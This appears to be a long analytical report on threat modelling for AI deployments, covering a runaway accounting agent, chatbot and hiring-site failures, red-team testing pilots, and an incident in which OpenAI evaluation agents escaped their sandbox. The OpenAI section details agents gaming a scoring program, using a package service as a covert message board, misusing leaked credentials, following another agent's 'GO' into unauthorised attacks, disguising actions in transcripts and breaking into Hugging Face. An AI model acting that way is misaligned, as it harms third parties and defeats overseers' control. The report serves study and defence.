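Churchill (2026) gives more detail in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, though he is retelling Mandiant's account without first-hand knowledge. The agent looked for discrepancies in the accounts of an unnamed financial-services company, and could both read and change the billing databases. It came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed, but the agent kept trying to correct the record.

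This deployment had no guardrail to limit the agent's calls. The agent made 15,000 calls an hour, or about 250 a minute, at roughly $3.33 each, so its calls cost more than $800 a minute.

A spending alert would probably have come too late. Amazon's cloud logs record a call within minutes, but its cost appears in the billing data a day later (InfoQ, 2026). The financial company's cloud provider is not public, but with a similar delay, the alert would have arrived long after the loop had ended. An alert based on the number of calls would have been much better. If it had gone off after five minutes, the agent would have made 1,250 calls and spent about $4,200, plus whatever it spent before someone responded.

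A tester who gave this agent a damaged record might well have started the loop. Churchill argues that adversarial testing could not have caught the fault because there was no adversary, but that is true only if testers always play attackers. Microsoft's red team also tests ordinary use.

### The missing register rows

The following rows, including their figures and owners, are constructed with hindsight.

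| Threat | Test and pass mark | Guardrail | Governance entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The airline's chatbot promises a discount that the policy excludes | Staff ask 300 questions covering every discount and refund rule; no answer contradicts the policy | For these subjects, the chatbot shows the text of the current policy page | The head of fares accepts an error rate of up to 1% for six months, and the airline honours whatever the chatbot promised |
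| Someone with a login for one restaurant reads another restaurant's applications | Testers log in to one test restaurant and request 500 records from another, using every function that takes a record number; the server refuses them all | The server checks who owns a record before sending it; accounts expire after 90 days without use | The head of security closes this risk, and accepts that a stolen login still opens one restaurant's records |
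| An error sends the accounting agent into a loop of paid calls | In a copy of the system, testers supply damaged records and switch off the formatting tool; the agent stops by call 300 and alerts a person | A counter blocks further calls until a person restarts the agent; an accountant approves changes to the accounts | The finance director accepts a loss of up to $1,000 each time the agent stops |

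The airline has to test the chatbot on every rule, because it could answer every baggage question correctly and still get every bereavement fare question wrong. If it answers 300 test questions without an error, the 3/*n* rule implies that its error rate on similar questions could still be up to about 1%. If the chatbot answers 1,000 questions a year about discounts and refunds, up to about 10 answers could be wrong, and the airline would pay about $6,500 a year if each cost as much as Moffatt's. This risk would rightly rank low on most risk registers. The airline could have carried it cheaply, without passing it on to customers, by agreeing in advance to honour the chatbot's promises.

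For McHire, the ownership check matters more than the password. A stronger password would have kept Carroll and Curry out of the test account, but a restaurant employee could still have changed the record number. The same kind of flaw is worse when an agent can act. In a test described in Mandiant's March 2026 report, the red team changed a user ID to plant an instruction in someone else's profile. The agent then emailed that person's private data to the testers each time the person logged in.

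The accounting agent would have reached a 300-call limit after 72 seconds, at a cost of about $1,000. The limit must hold until a person restarts the agent, because if it reset every hour, an unnoticed loop could cost $24,000 a day. A few test runs are much better evidence that the counter works than they would be for a text filter, because the counter is ordinary software.

SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* describes a simulation by the data security company Forcepoint, in which a false source kept giving a research agent more subtopics to investigate. Without a budget or a depth limit, the agent made 500 calls, the cap Forcepoint had set for the demonstration, and could have continued. With both limits, plus a circuit breaker that stops a run when tasks multiply too quickly, it made one call. The ratio between the two results means little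 because Forcepoint chose the cap.

A limit on calls would not have protected the company's accounts, because the agent could have made a damaging change on its first call. Changes therefore need an accountant's approval, as Churchill also suggests.

The row also establishes who is responsible for the cost. Forcepoint's Jyotika Singh, quoted in TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?*, says that security teams seldom watch cloud bills and finance teams seldom review how an agent works. If the finance director has to accept a maximum loss, an engineer has to tell her what it is, and there is no maximum unless calls are limited.

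### What fills the gap

Mandiant found that organisations eager to deploy AI tools often overlook or postpone threat modelling. Their engineers, testers and managers still protect, test and approve these systems, but they have to take their direction from something other than a threat model.

Testers tend to try familiar attacks. According to ian.sh, for example, Carroll and Curry tried prompt injection on Olivia before they looked at the staff login. It failed, apparently because the chatbot could choose only from prepared replies. If they had stopped there, they could have truthfully reported that the chatbot resisted prompt injection, while the applicants' data remained open to anyone who guessed the password. As outsiders with no instructions, they were free to look further. A hired tester with two days and an order to "test the chatbot" might well have stopped, and something similar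 may have happened in Paradox.ai's own penetration tests, but both points are inferences.

Companies tend to choose guardrails from standard lists. The closest documented example is the company whose leaders wanted protection against model theft and data poisoning although it had no model of its own. Mandiant does not report where they got the idea, but both threats commonly appear in lists of AI risks, and Mandiant often saw security leaders prioritize such theoretical risks. A standard control can also miss the threat it is meant to stop, as the approved list did in Mandiant's GitHub test.

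Still, a catalogue is much better than nothing. According to SC Media, OWASP's top-ten list includes "unbounded consumption", meaning a lack of proper limits on the resources an application uses. The accounting agent's engineers could have found their missing guardrail there. But it ranked tenth in the 2025 edition and only sixth in 2026, so a team working down the list might have run out of time before reaching it. The ranking reflects the industry's general concerns, but for an agent that makes paid calls without supervision, the risk belongs near the top. A catalogue of attacks would have helped Air Canada less, because its chatbot gave the wrong answer to an honest question.

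Managers sign a general assurance. In February 2019, Paradox.ai announced that it had passed audits under two respected security standards, ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II (Krebs on Security, 2025). When Krebs asked how this fitted with the password "123456", the company replied that it had not held its contractors to its internal standards at the time. It says it has since changed this and tightened its password rules several times.

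The audits may have been sound. The test account was last used in 2019 but could have been created after the auditors left, so there is no proof they overlooked it. But a customer who reads "ISO 27001" will probably assume it covers everyone who works on the product.

Similar doubts apply to Paradox.ai's later assurance that the McHire problem affected only one client. Krebs on Security found that malware had stolen passwords from one of the company's developers in Vietnam in June 2025. He had at one point used the same seven-digit password for accounts at several large clients, including Pepsi and Lockheed Martin. Paradox.ai replied that few of the stolen passwords still worked and that it had required a more secure login system since 2020. But the stolen data included the developer's password for that system and a login cookie set to expire in December. There is no evidence that anyone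 used these to reach applicants' data, and the McHire flaws may have affected only McDonald's.

An attestation based on the register would have been narrower and easier to check. Paradox.ai could have stated that on a given date a tester logged in to one restaurant's account, requested 500 applications belonging to another restaurant and received none. McDonald's could then have repeated the test with two of its own restaurants.

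## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in internal evaluations, before any release, whereas Air Canada, Paradox.ai and the unnamed financial company each had a product in service when it failed. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part, in a test configuration with reduced safeguards. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

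OpenAI has since described which threats its controls were meant to address, so outsiders can compare that description with what the agents did.

### What the sandbox was meant to prevent

The evaluation, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. An agent proves its success by retrieving hidden data called a flag. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests from customers. OpenAI therefore depended heavily on keeping the agents isolated.

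Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them use its self-hosted copy of Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog. Artifactory could fetch software from the internet, so the agents did not need their own connection. Artifactory was therefore an important trust boundary, because untrusted agents sent requests to a service with internet access, and many of them shared one login.

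According to OpenAI's August technical report, the controls addressed three risks: uncontrolled outbound traffic, contact with prohibited sites, and too little information about which model had done what on the network. OpenAI says the controls balanced security and usefulness "based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time".

OpenAI had anticipated that agents might reach prohibited sites through uncontrolled traffic, as they did, but it underestimated the agents. Controls like these suit a program that makes a forbidden connection by mistake or after a brief attempt, but they are much weaker against an attacker that studies the package service for days and shares what it learns with hundreds of others. OpenAI now advises companies to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction, or that human limits on attention and coordination will slow them down.

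The actor had also changed, while the controls stayed much the same. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, using reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. The training sometimes rewarded agents that had cheated. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it got into where the original was stored and copied it. OpenAI later found that this kind of probing had increased during a training run used to develop the research model.

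### Two months of warnings

OpenAI's report and an accompanying post, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), give the following sequence.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 8 | An agent with a task it could not complete offline tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed | No response reported |
| May 12–13 | Agents began leaving notes for each other in Artifactory, which became a message board | No response reported |
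| May 26 | Agents reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | Agents gained administrator rights in Artifactory | After an alert on June 27, responders traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Their heavy traffic made Artifactory fail | Responders found the administrator-level compromise and took the service offline |
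| July 6–7 | Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed | OpenAI rebuilt the service, reported the flaw to JFrog and resumed the evaluations on July 7 |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again and built a new message board | No response reported |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | No response reported |
| July 19–20 | Agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters | An alert led OpenAI to stop the evaluations and, on July 20, to recognise its link to the Hugging Face attack |

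The agents got back on the internet at 12:06 a.m. on July 8, about a day after the evaluations resumed, despite the repairs made in early July. Over the following days they collected login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. They then ran their own commands on 41 of the site's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI did not detect the break-in. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI contacted the site the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. The July 19 alert concerned the agents' attack on OpenAI. Responders connected the two attacks when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its investigation.

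### What the agents were trying to achieve

OpenAI invited researchers from METR and from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. The researchers worked at OpenAI for six days and read the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the board between July 8 and July 13, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

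Many of the agents had an impossible task, because ExploitGym gives each agent a specific weakness to exploit and its developers cannot always tell whether that weakness is exploitable. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flags. They looked for a way to deceive the program, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

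The scoring program made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had. Breaking into another company's systems did not improve their scores.

OpenAI's report puts more weight on the agents' search for answers online, whereas Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. A company whose threat model covers only stolen answers might protect only the answer file, but agents that want to fool the scoring have a reason to attack anything that might reveal how it works.

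The agents also organised themselves. While it was active, one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that originated with it. Some agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and joined in anyway, while others refused. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the hesitant agent treated as permission.

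These findings are more independent than OpenAI's own account, but they have limits. The researchers relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and they say these agents are often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They also say they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, but that they stand by their conclusions.

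### What had OpenAI tested against its own agents?

OpenAI writes that it had "tested and validated" the sandbox but gives no details of the tests, so it is unclear whether anyone had asked its models to try to escape. The remedies suggest that it had done too little of this. In August, OpenAI was still developing tools that use its own models to test the isolation regularly, and working towards continuous red teaming by agents.

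Testing one agent at a time would probably have missed the worst of the problem. A single agent might find a flaw and then run out of time, or obtain a password it could not use, but the next agent could continue from there through the message board. A suitable red-team test would have run many agents in separate sandboxes and given one of them a unique phrase. The isolation would fail if any other agent obtained the phrase or if any agent contacted an outside server. Testers could design this test without knowing of any flaw in Artifactory.

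The evaluations were close to such a test, because they put agents skilled at hacking inside the environment. But OpenAI scored the agents on finding flags, and nobody measured whether they stayed inside. By the end of June, the agents had in effect carried out an unplanned red-team exercise and shown that the package service could be used to reach the internet. The natural next step was to repeat the exercise after the repairs of July 5 and 6, before restarting the full evaluations. OpenAI does not mention such a test in its account of the restart.

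OpenAI could also have tested what its agents do when they are stuck. Before the incident, none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Per task, that is about 47 times the rate for the other 700:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

An unsolved task may still be solvable, but the pattern is clear. Agents that used more reasoning were also more likely to join the board. A tester could have given a few agents a deliberately broken task and plenty of time, then watched where they went. The accounting agent needed the same kind of test.

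### The guardrails that did not run

OpenAI ran these evaluations without several of the safeguards it uses for customers. It also left out the software that monitors many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. After the incident, OpenAI tried the missing safeguards on the same kind of activity.

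| Missing safeguard | What OpenAI found afterwards |
|---|---|
| Classifiers that block dangerous hacking tasks | They would have flagged the agents' answers in high-risk ExploitGym tasks as unsafe |
| The standing instructions and software that surround the model in a product | They can make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure outside the task |
| Auto-review, in which another model checks actions that need extra permissions | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested |
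| Monitoring of the chain of thought | The August version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in |

Switching off the classifiers was justified because the evaluation could not have measured hacking ability with them on. That reason does not apply to monitoring, which does not change what the models can do. OpenAI explains that it had focused its monitoring on coding work and paid less attention to research. A threat register that recorded why each missing safeguard was left out might have shown that the reason for switching off the classifiers did not cover monitoring.

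The 100-fold reduction comes from preliminary experiments, and it would be less protective in a large evaluation than it sounds. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July. Suppose, with invented figures, that it runs 20,000 agents and each has an independent 1% chance of breaking out. On average 200 will do so. If the chance falls to 0.01%, the average is 2, but the probability that at least one agent breaks out is still

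1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%.

When agents share a message board, it can be enough for one to succeed, because that agent can tell the rest. Standard instructions would probably also have made the other agents less willing to join, so the attack might have stayed small. But OpenAI could not have relied on those instructions to prevent it.

The monitoring result may also overstate how well the monitor would detect an unfamiliar kind of attack. OpenAI reviewed its old training runs and evaluations with monitors that it had improved by studying the incident. If the August version includes those improvements, it was partly trained to recognise the events on which OpenAI then tested it.

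Some agents also tried to disguise their actions in their own transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found successful disguises, all small-scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the records its monitors ultimately read. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a separate record, and a future threat model should establish whether agents can alter that record.

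An alert also has to lead somebody to act. A monitoring tool had already raised one on June 27, two weeks before the break-in.

### What the people in charge did not know

On June 27, responders found that ExploitGym agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and to move through the network. An internal team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access a month earlier. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response on July 5 and 6 did not know that the board existed or how significant the communication between agents was.

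They therefore dealt only with the compromised package service. They removed the shared login from new research work, blocked the vulnerable parts of Artifactory and restricted the requests that agents could make. These were sensible repairs, but when the evaluations resumed, there was still a wider threat that agents would use any service they could reach to contact each other and the internet.

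OpenAI has not named the person who approved the restart or published a record of the risks that person accepted. To record the remaining risk in an entry like the email company's, someone would have had to write that agents had reached the internet in May, that OpenAI had repaired one route, and that nobody had tested whether the agents could find another. The evaluations might still have resumed, but the person signing would have known that agents could reach the internet again.

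In June, on-call staff had to decide whether to interrupt a run. They may have had no register entry that classed a sandbox escape as more serious than an ordinary fault. OpenAI now plans to define which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop an activity or approve its restart.

### Was it a rare coincidence?

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The agents had impossible tasks, they persisted for a long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their goals. They also exploited flaws that neither OpenAI nor JFrog knew about.

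This defence has some merit. The agents got out again through a different flaw from the one OpenAI repaired in early July, and no threat model could have listed a flaw that nobody had discovered. The warnings also look clearer in the timeline than they probably did to staff, who had to pick them out from other alerts. OpenAI has not said how many other alerts there were.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report emphasises that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the attack. By the end of May, some agents in OpenAI's systems had faced impossible tasks, some had kept trying, and some had helped each other get onto the internet.

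Earlier incidents had also involved Hugging Face. On May 13, an agent looking for a missing file used a Hugging Face credential that someone had left public. On May 26, agents used other exposed credentials to create a repository on the site. The May 26 events arose in unrelated research, and OpenAI has found no evidence connecting them to the July attack. But they showed that its agents would use strangers' credentials on Hugging Face when they were stuck, which was how the July break-in began.

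The three conditions were also less independent than "confluence" suggests. OpenAI had trained the model for persistence and collaboration, then gave it a long time to work on an evaluation in which more than a fifth of the tasks had never been solved. All three were therefore likely to occur together. The open message board may have made matters worse, because OpenAI trained the research model during the weeks when agents could use the board. When the model's agents lost the first board, they soon found a way to build another.

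Other cases make it harder to call the behaviour rare. On July 19, agents based on a different internal model used material left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access to Artifactory. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed since the attack that their models hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on the day the company recognised its link to the Hugging Face attack, describes another model built for long tasks that had failed during internal use in ways existing evaluations had not covered. OpenAI had paused access to that model.

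The critics have the better argument. OpenAI could not have predicted the particular flaws, but by late May it had enough evidence to write down the threat that agents would use the package service to reach the internet and each other. It did not need to know how an attacker would get in to do this, just as FDA does not need to know that to assume a hospital network is hostile. OpenAI seems undecided about how much blame to accept. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in a post published the same day it wrote that they "should have".

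### What OpenAI changed

On July 20, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and cut off the research sandboxes' outbound network access. It later removed Artifactory from that environment. By July 25, it had stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it.

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports. The attack was one reason. The other, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), was early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. That month, OpenAI also began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, the document that defines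 such thresholds. Much of it dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

Monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

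This rule reverses the June default by making a genuine breach of a critical boundary a reason in itself to pause. On June 27, the on-call staff found that the alert was genuine but let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. An hour would also have been fast enough in July, when the agents took almost 13 hours to get from running code on one Hugging Face server to controlling several clusters. According to OpenAI's report, people still have to pause the work, and a system that stops evaluations when nobody responds is in development. CyberScoop, however, writes that unresolved alerts will pause the work automatically.

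Researchers warn in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI is therefore also changing its training. Models will be rewarded for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, and will practise rejecting unauthorized instructions from other agents. OpenAI also requires Astra to pass an evaluation of its behaviour before more employees can use it. These measures address the causes of the agents' behaviour, but it is harder to verify that they work than to verify that a connection is blocked. A model may learn to stop at the kinds of broken task it has practised but still persist with others.

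### Safety cases before training continues

On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The safety case would cover what the model itself might do before anyone outside the company uses it, unlike a safety case for misuse. OpenAI's first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation. The company calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

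The requirement's most useful feature is its timing. Most of the reviews described so far take place before a release, so they would have missed the research model, which would never have been released. Requiring a review before a run can continue would also have covered the restart on July 7. OpenAI would have had to argue that its agents could not reach the internet or each other, which the observations from May and June contradicted. But the argument would have failed only if its author had known about those observations. A safety case therefore needs to be traceable to alerts and incidents, including those that another team has dismissed.

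By November 18, OpenAI had introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access and no longer relies on sandboxes alone to contain them. To red-team this containment, teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, escape their boundaries or contact agents from which they should be isolated. OpenAI drew these targets from its experience with the agents of May and June, which had done all three. It also monitors all internal use of frontier models with tools in case the containment fails.

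It is less clear who signs off. Models need a safety review to move from research to internal use, and from internal use to release. OpenAI says its decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This wording allows for decisions that neither body examines.

Outsiders have not fully checked the remedies either. Wijk and colleagues' investigation covered neither the remedies nor OpenAI's handling of the earlier warnings. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the planned countermeasures would address the causes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so it suggests publishing the basic facts first. Public authorities may get some answers sooner. According to CyberScoop,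 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI for more details in August, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena.

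## Field trials in New York and Singapore

The failures at Air Canada, Paradox.ai and OpenAI are only weak evidence that threat modelling is useful, because anyone can add the missing threat to a model once the damage is known. A field trial, in which an organisation adopts threat modelling and someone records what follows, is better evidence. It can address three separate claims: that threat modelling helps people find more of the risks that matter, that organisations then build controls against those risks, and that the controls reduce harm. Each claim can be true without the next, since a company may find a risk and ignore it, or build a control against an attack that never comes.

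### Two hours of training in New York

New York City Cyber Command protects the city government's networks, which serve more than 300,000 employees. In 2017 it let researchers teach its staff threat modelling and study the results. In *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues (2018) call the study the largest real-world evaluation of threat modelling they know of.

Twenty-five of the agency's 67 employees completed the study, and 18 of them were technicians such as security engineers. They averaged almost 15 years of experience, but none had ever used a threat-modelling method. The agency mostly bought security products that met city and industry guidelines. Thirteen of the 25 were unsure which policies or programmes the agency used to assess the city's security.

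The method, Center of Gravity, comes from nineteenth-century military strategy. An employee states an objective, lists the assets that support it, and picks the one that all the others depend on. She then works out what that asset does, what it needs in order to do it, and what would leave each of those needs unmet. Next she asks who or what could cause this, by malice or by accident, and what they would need to do so. Finally, she writes a defence plan.

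Suppose she picks the server behind the city's website. Administrators need accounts to run it, and a thief with a stolen password could take one over, but only if the password alone is enough to log in. Her plan would therefore require multi-factor authentication, which is a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone.

The instructor taught the method in a one-hour class, using the Galactic Empire from *Star Wars* and an invented online shop as examples to avoid suggesting answers about the city's own systems. Each participant then applied the method to their own job in an individual session. On average, they produced a defence plan in under 37 minutes.

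### What the staff found and what the agency built

Twelve of the 25 said they had discovered something about their systems that they had never considered. One administrative worker realised the implications of having a shared drive and an internal wiki open to everyone. Of the other 13, seven said the method only rearranged ideas they already used.

Participants' answers varied with their jobs. Sixteen of the 18 technicians decided that everything depended on a digital tool such as a firewall or server, while four of the six people in support roles chose relationships, funding or policies. If only engineers write a threat model, it will probably include little about relationships, funding or policies.

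Two of the agency's leaders judged the work together. They thought all the vulnerabilities were accurate and that 24 of the 25 plans would address the threats, though they rated eight of those plans only "somewhat likely" to do so. The researchers had included a fake participant, whom both leaders spotted. The leaders knew the systems well, but they were judging their own staff's work. No comparison group spent the same two hours discussing threats without the method, so some of the benefit may have come from having time to think.

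The plans contained 147 proposals. Participants called 33% of them new, 31% improvements to existing defences, and 36% things the agency already did well enough. The 64% that Stevens and colleagues report as "new and unimplemented" includes the improvements to existing defences, so it somewhat overstates how much was new. Nine plans were too vague to carry out. One security analyst's plan contained little more than "Better change control".

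Within a week, six participants had put up a board of urgent priorities on a meeting-room wall, which the leaders later used to track progress. After 30 days, 21 of the 25 participants said they had put at least one of their proposals into practice. After 120 days, the researchers counted eight kinds of new control. Some were in place, such as a rule that two people must handle any change to the lists controlling network access. Others had barely started, such as controls on physical access to equipment, where the agency was still "working with" other bodies. The researchers had data on the results of three of the eight kinds.

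| Control | What the agency did | Result within 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | Required it for 80 accounts | Stopped attackers at five accounts with special rights |
| Monitoring | Put 1,331 sensors on computers that had none | Detected 541 intrusion attempts, 59 of them critical |
| Bug bounty | Invited 17 outside researchers to attack a web service for 24 hours | Found three unknown flaws, which the agency repaired |

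The most convincing result is that the new second step protected five accounts. Attackers abroad tried to hijack seven accounts, and the ordinary limit on password attempts stopped them at two. At the other five, they reached the second step, so they had presumably entered the right password, which would have been enough to get in before the study.

The 541 intrusion attempts are harder to interpret because nobody had monitored those computers before, so there is no earlier figure to compare them with. Some attempts may also have come from infections that predated the sensors. The engineer in charge of the sensors said that all 541 could have led to a successful attack or an outage. He may be right, but that doesn't show how many would have.

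The city might also have adopted multi-factor authentication that year without any training, since the measure was already well known. The study had no control group to test this possibility. Stevens and colleagues fairly reply that the agency already followed the applicable standards, which had not led it to these measures.

These trials concerned conventional systems, so they apply to AI deployments only by analogy. They suggest that staff can learn to produce useful defence plans in an afternoon, but not that staff would think of prompt injection or that a guardrail around a language model would be as reliable as a login check.

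### Seventeen AI applications in Singapore

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which did concern generative AI, was started in February 2025 by the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). It paired 17 organisations that had deployed AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. According to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), the deploying organisations came from ten industries, including banking, healthcare and technology. Nine of the applications were in full use, seven were in limited release and one was still in testing. Twelve served the organisation's own staff.

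Each organisation first named the risks that mattered most to it, and the testers then designed tests for some of them. This is the step from a threat register to a red-team target, although few of the participants would have called it threat modelling. Most tests used a few hundred cases, and many pairs of organisations and testers spent 50 to 100 hours on the whole exercise.

The pilot cannot show how well any of this worked, because the organisers wanted to know how people chose and designed their tests and deliberately did not ask for the results. Leaving the scores private may well have attracted more companies, but nobody can work out from the published material how many faults the testers found or how many the companies fixed.

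### Why context decides what to test

Inaccurate or incomplete answers were the most common risk, listed for 15 applications. Breaches of regulation and unsafe content were listed for nine each, and security for three. Most of these applications summarised or searched documents for employees, who would be harmed more often by wrong figures than by hackers. A team that worked down a catalogue of attacks would have started with security instead.

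The foundation advises developers to "test what matters", and its examples show why a general test is a poor substitute. Fourtitude supplies a chatbot to public bodies and utilities in Malaysia, and feared that it would offend religious, cultural or racial sensitivities. AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025) describes a grey zone between acceptable and unacceptable answers that depends on local norms and legal precedents, so Fourtitude had to give the testers examples to build on. Another example is a program that summarises colonoscopy reports, where the number of polyps can matter more than everything else in the summary. A standard quality score may weight every fact equally, and would then pass a summary that gave the wrong number of polyps.

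Participants narrowed their risks in two ways. Some started with a comprehensive list and rated each entry for their own case, which gives a regulated company something to show its regulator. Others started by asking what would hurt them and their users, much as Microsoft's red team works backward from the harm. The foundation found the second approach faster, though a company that uses it may have to justify its choices later.

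The trial at CheckMate, a volunteer group that runs a fact-checking service on WhatsApp, had the clearest link between a threat model and a red team. People forward suspicious messages, and an AI agent searches the web, checks links and reports whether each message is a scam. AI Verify Foundation's *On-demand Scam and Online Fact-checker Using Agentic Workflow* (2025) sets out the failures that the testing firm Advai looked for.

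| Failure | Harm | Attack | Parts attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | The agent confirms a harmful fake message | Prompt injection | The agent's answer, its tools and the review step |
| Denial of service | A user gets no response | Prompt injection | The review step |
| Harmful content | The agent sends harmful text to a user | Jailbreak | The agent's answer and the review step |

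Advai first ran 450 ready-made prompts, most from public test sets, but these were a poor guide to how robust the service was. A scammer's message has to fool both the agent and the person who receives it, and general jailbreak sets contain few such messages. Advai's experts then wrote 386 prompts and used language models to produce 380 more in the same style.

One drawback of letting context decide is that companies choose the risks they are tested on. Some high-priority risks in the pilot went untested, and readers cannot tell whether lack of time was the only reason.

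### The airport chatbot

AskMax answers travellers' questions about check-in, transit, shops and transport at Singapore's Changi Airport. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025), the airport's operator was most concerned about users' safety, public trust and its own reputation. The operator worked with two testing firms.

PRISM Eval matched these concerns to six of its automated attack tool's 17 categories, including disinformation, contraband and violence. The tool sent AskMax about 27,000 hostile prompts, revising them as it went. Another model scored each reply from −2 (complete refusal) to +4 (detailed harmful information), and a score of at least 3 counted as a successful attack.

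Guardrails AI instead simulated ordinary travellers, with about 100 conversations on each topic. It looked for toxic language, false statements and needless refusals. To catch false statements, its software split each reply into separate claims and checked them against the airport's own information. Testing for needless refusals matters because a chatbot could withstand all 27,000 attacks by refusing every request, but it would then be useless to travellers.

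The testers changed their priorities partway through, after noticing recurring patterns in the conversations. A threat model should develop this way, but the foundation doesn't say what the patterns were. It describes a first round of tests, a round of improvements and a follow-up to check whether the improvements had worked, but not what was improved or by how much. No agreed standard existed for a robust public chatbot, so the airport judged the attack results against its own expectations.

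The number of tests deserves more care than it sometimes gets. In a guest article in the pilot's main report, Guardrails AI's co-founder Safeer Mohiuddin writes that catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time, with 99.99% confidence, takes about 10,000 prompts. In fact the chance of seeing even one such failure in 10,000 independent prompts is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts. The correction strengthens his main argument that testing everything by brute force is impractical, so testers have to choose what to test.

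### The hospital's report summaries

Changi General Hospital built a program that reads colonoscopy and laboratory reports, extracts eight key facts and recommends when to examine the patient again. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025), the two main risks are that the program gets a fact wrong and that its recommendation departs from the American guidelines the hospital follows. The hospital also distrusted the automatic score it had been using to judge the summaries. Because it hoped to stop having staff check every case, an unreliable score could let errors through unnoticed.

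The testing firm SoftServe used about 100 old reports for which medical experts had recorded the correct answers. It compared the facts and the recommendations separately with those answers. It also wrote the guidelines as ordinary code to check that each recommendation followed from the facts.

Checking the facts separately from the final recommendation caught errors that a test of the recommendation alone would have missed. In some cases the recommendation was right although a fact was wrong, because several criteria can lead to the same advice. For example, if one large polyp is reason enough for an early return and the program miscounts the small ones, that patient isn't harmed, but the same mistake could give another patient the wrong date.

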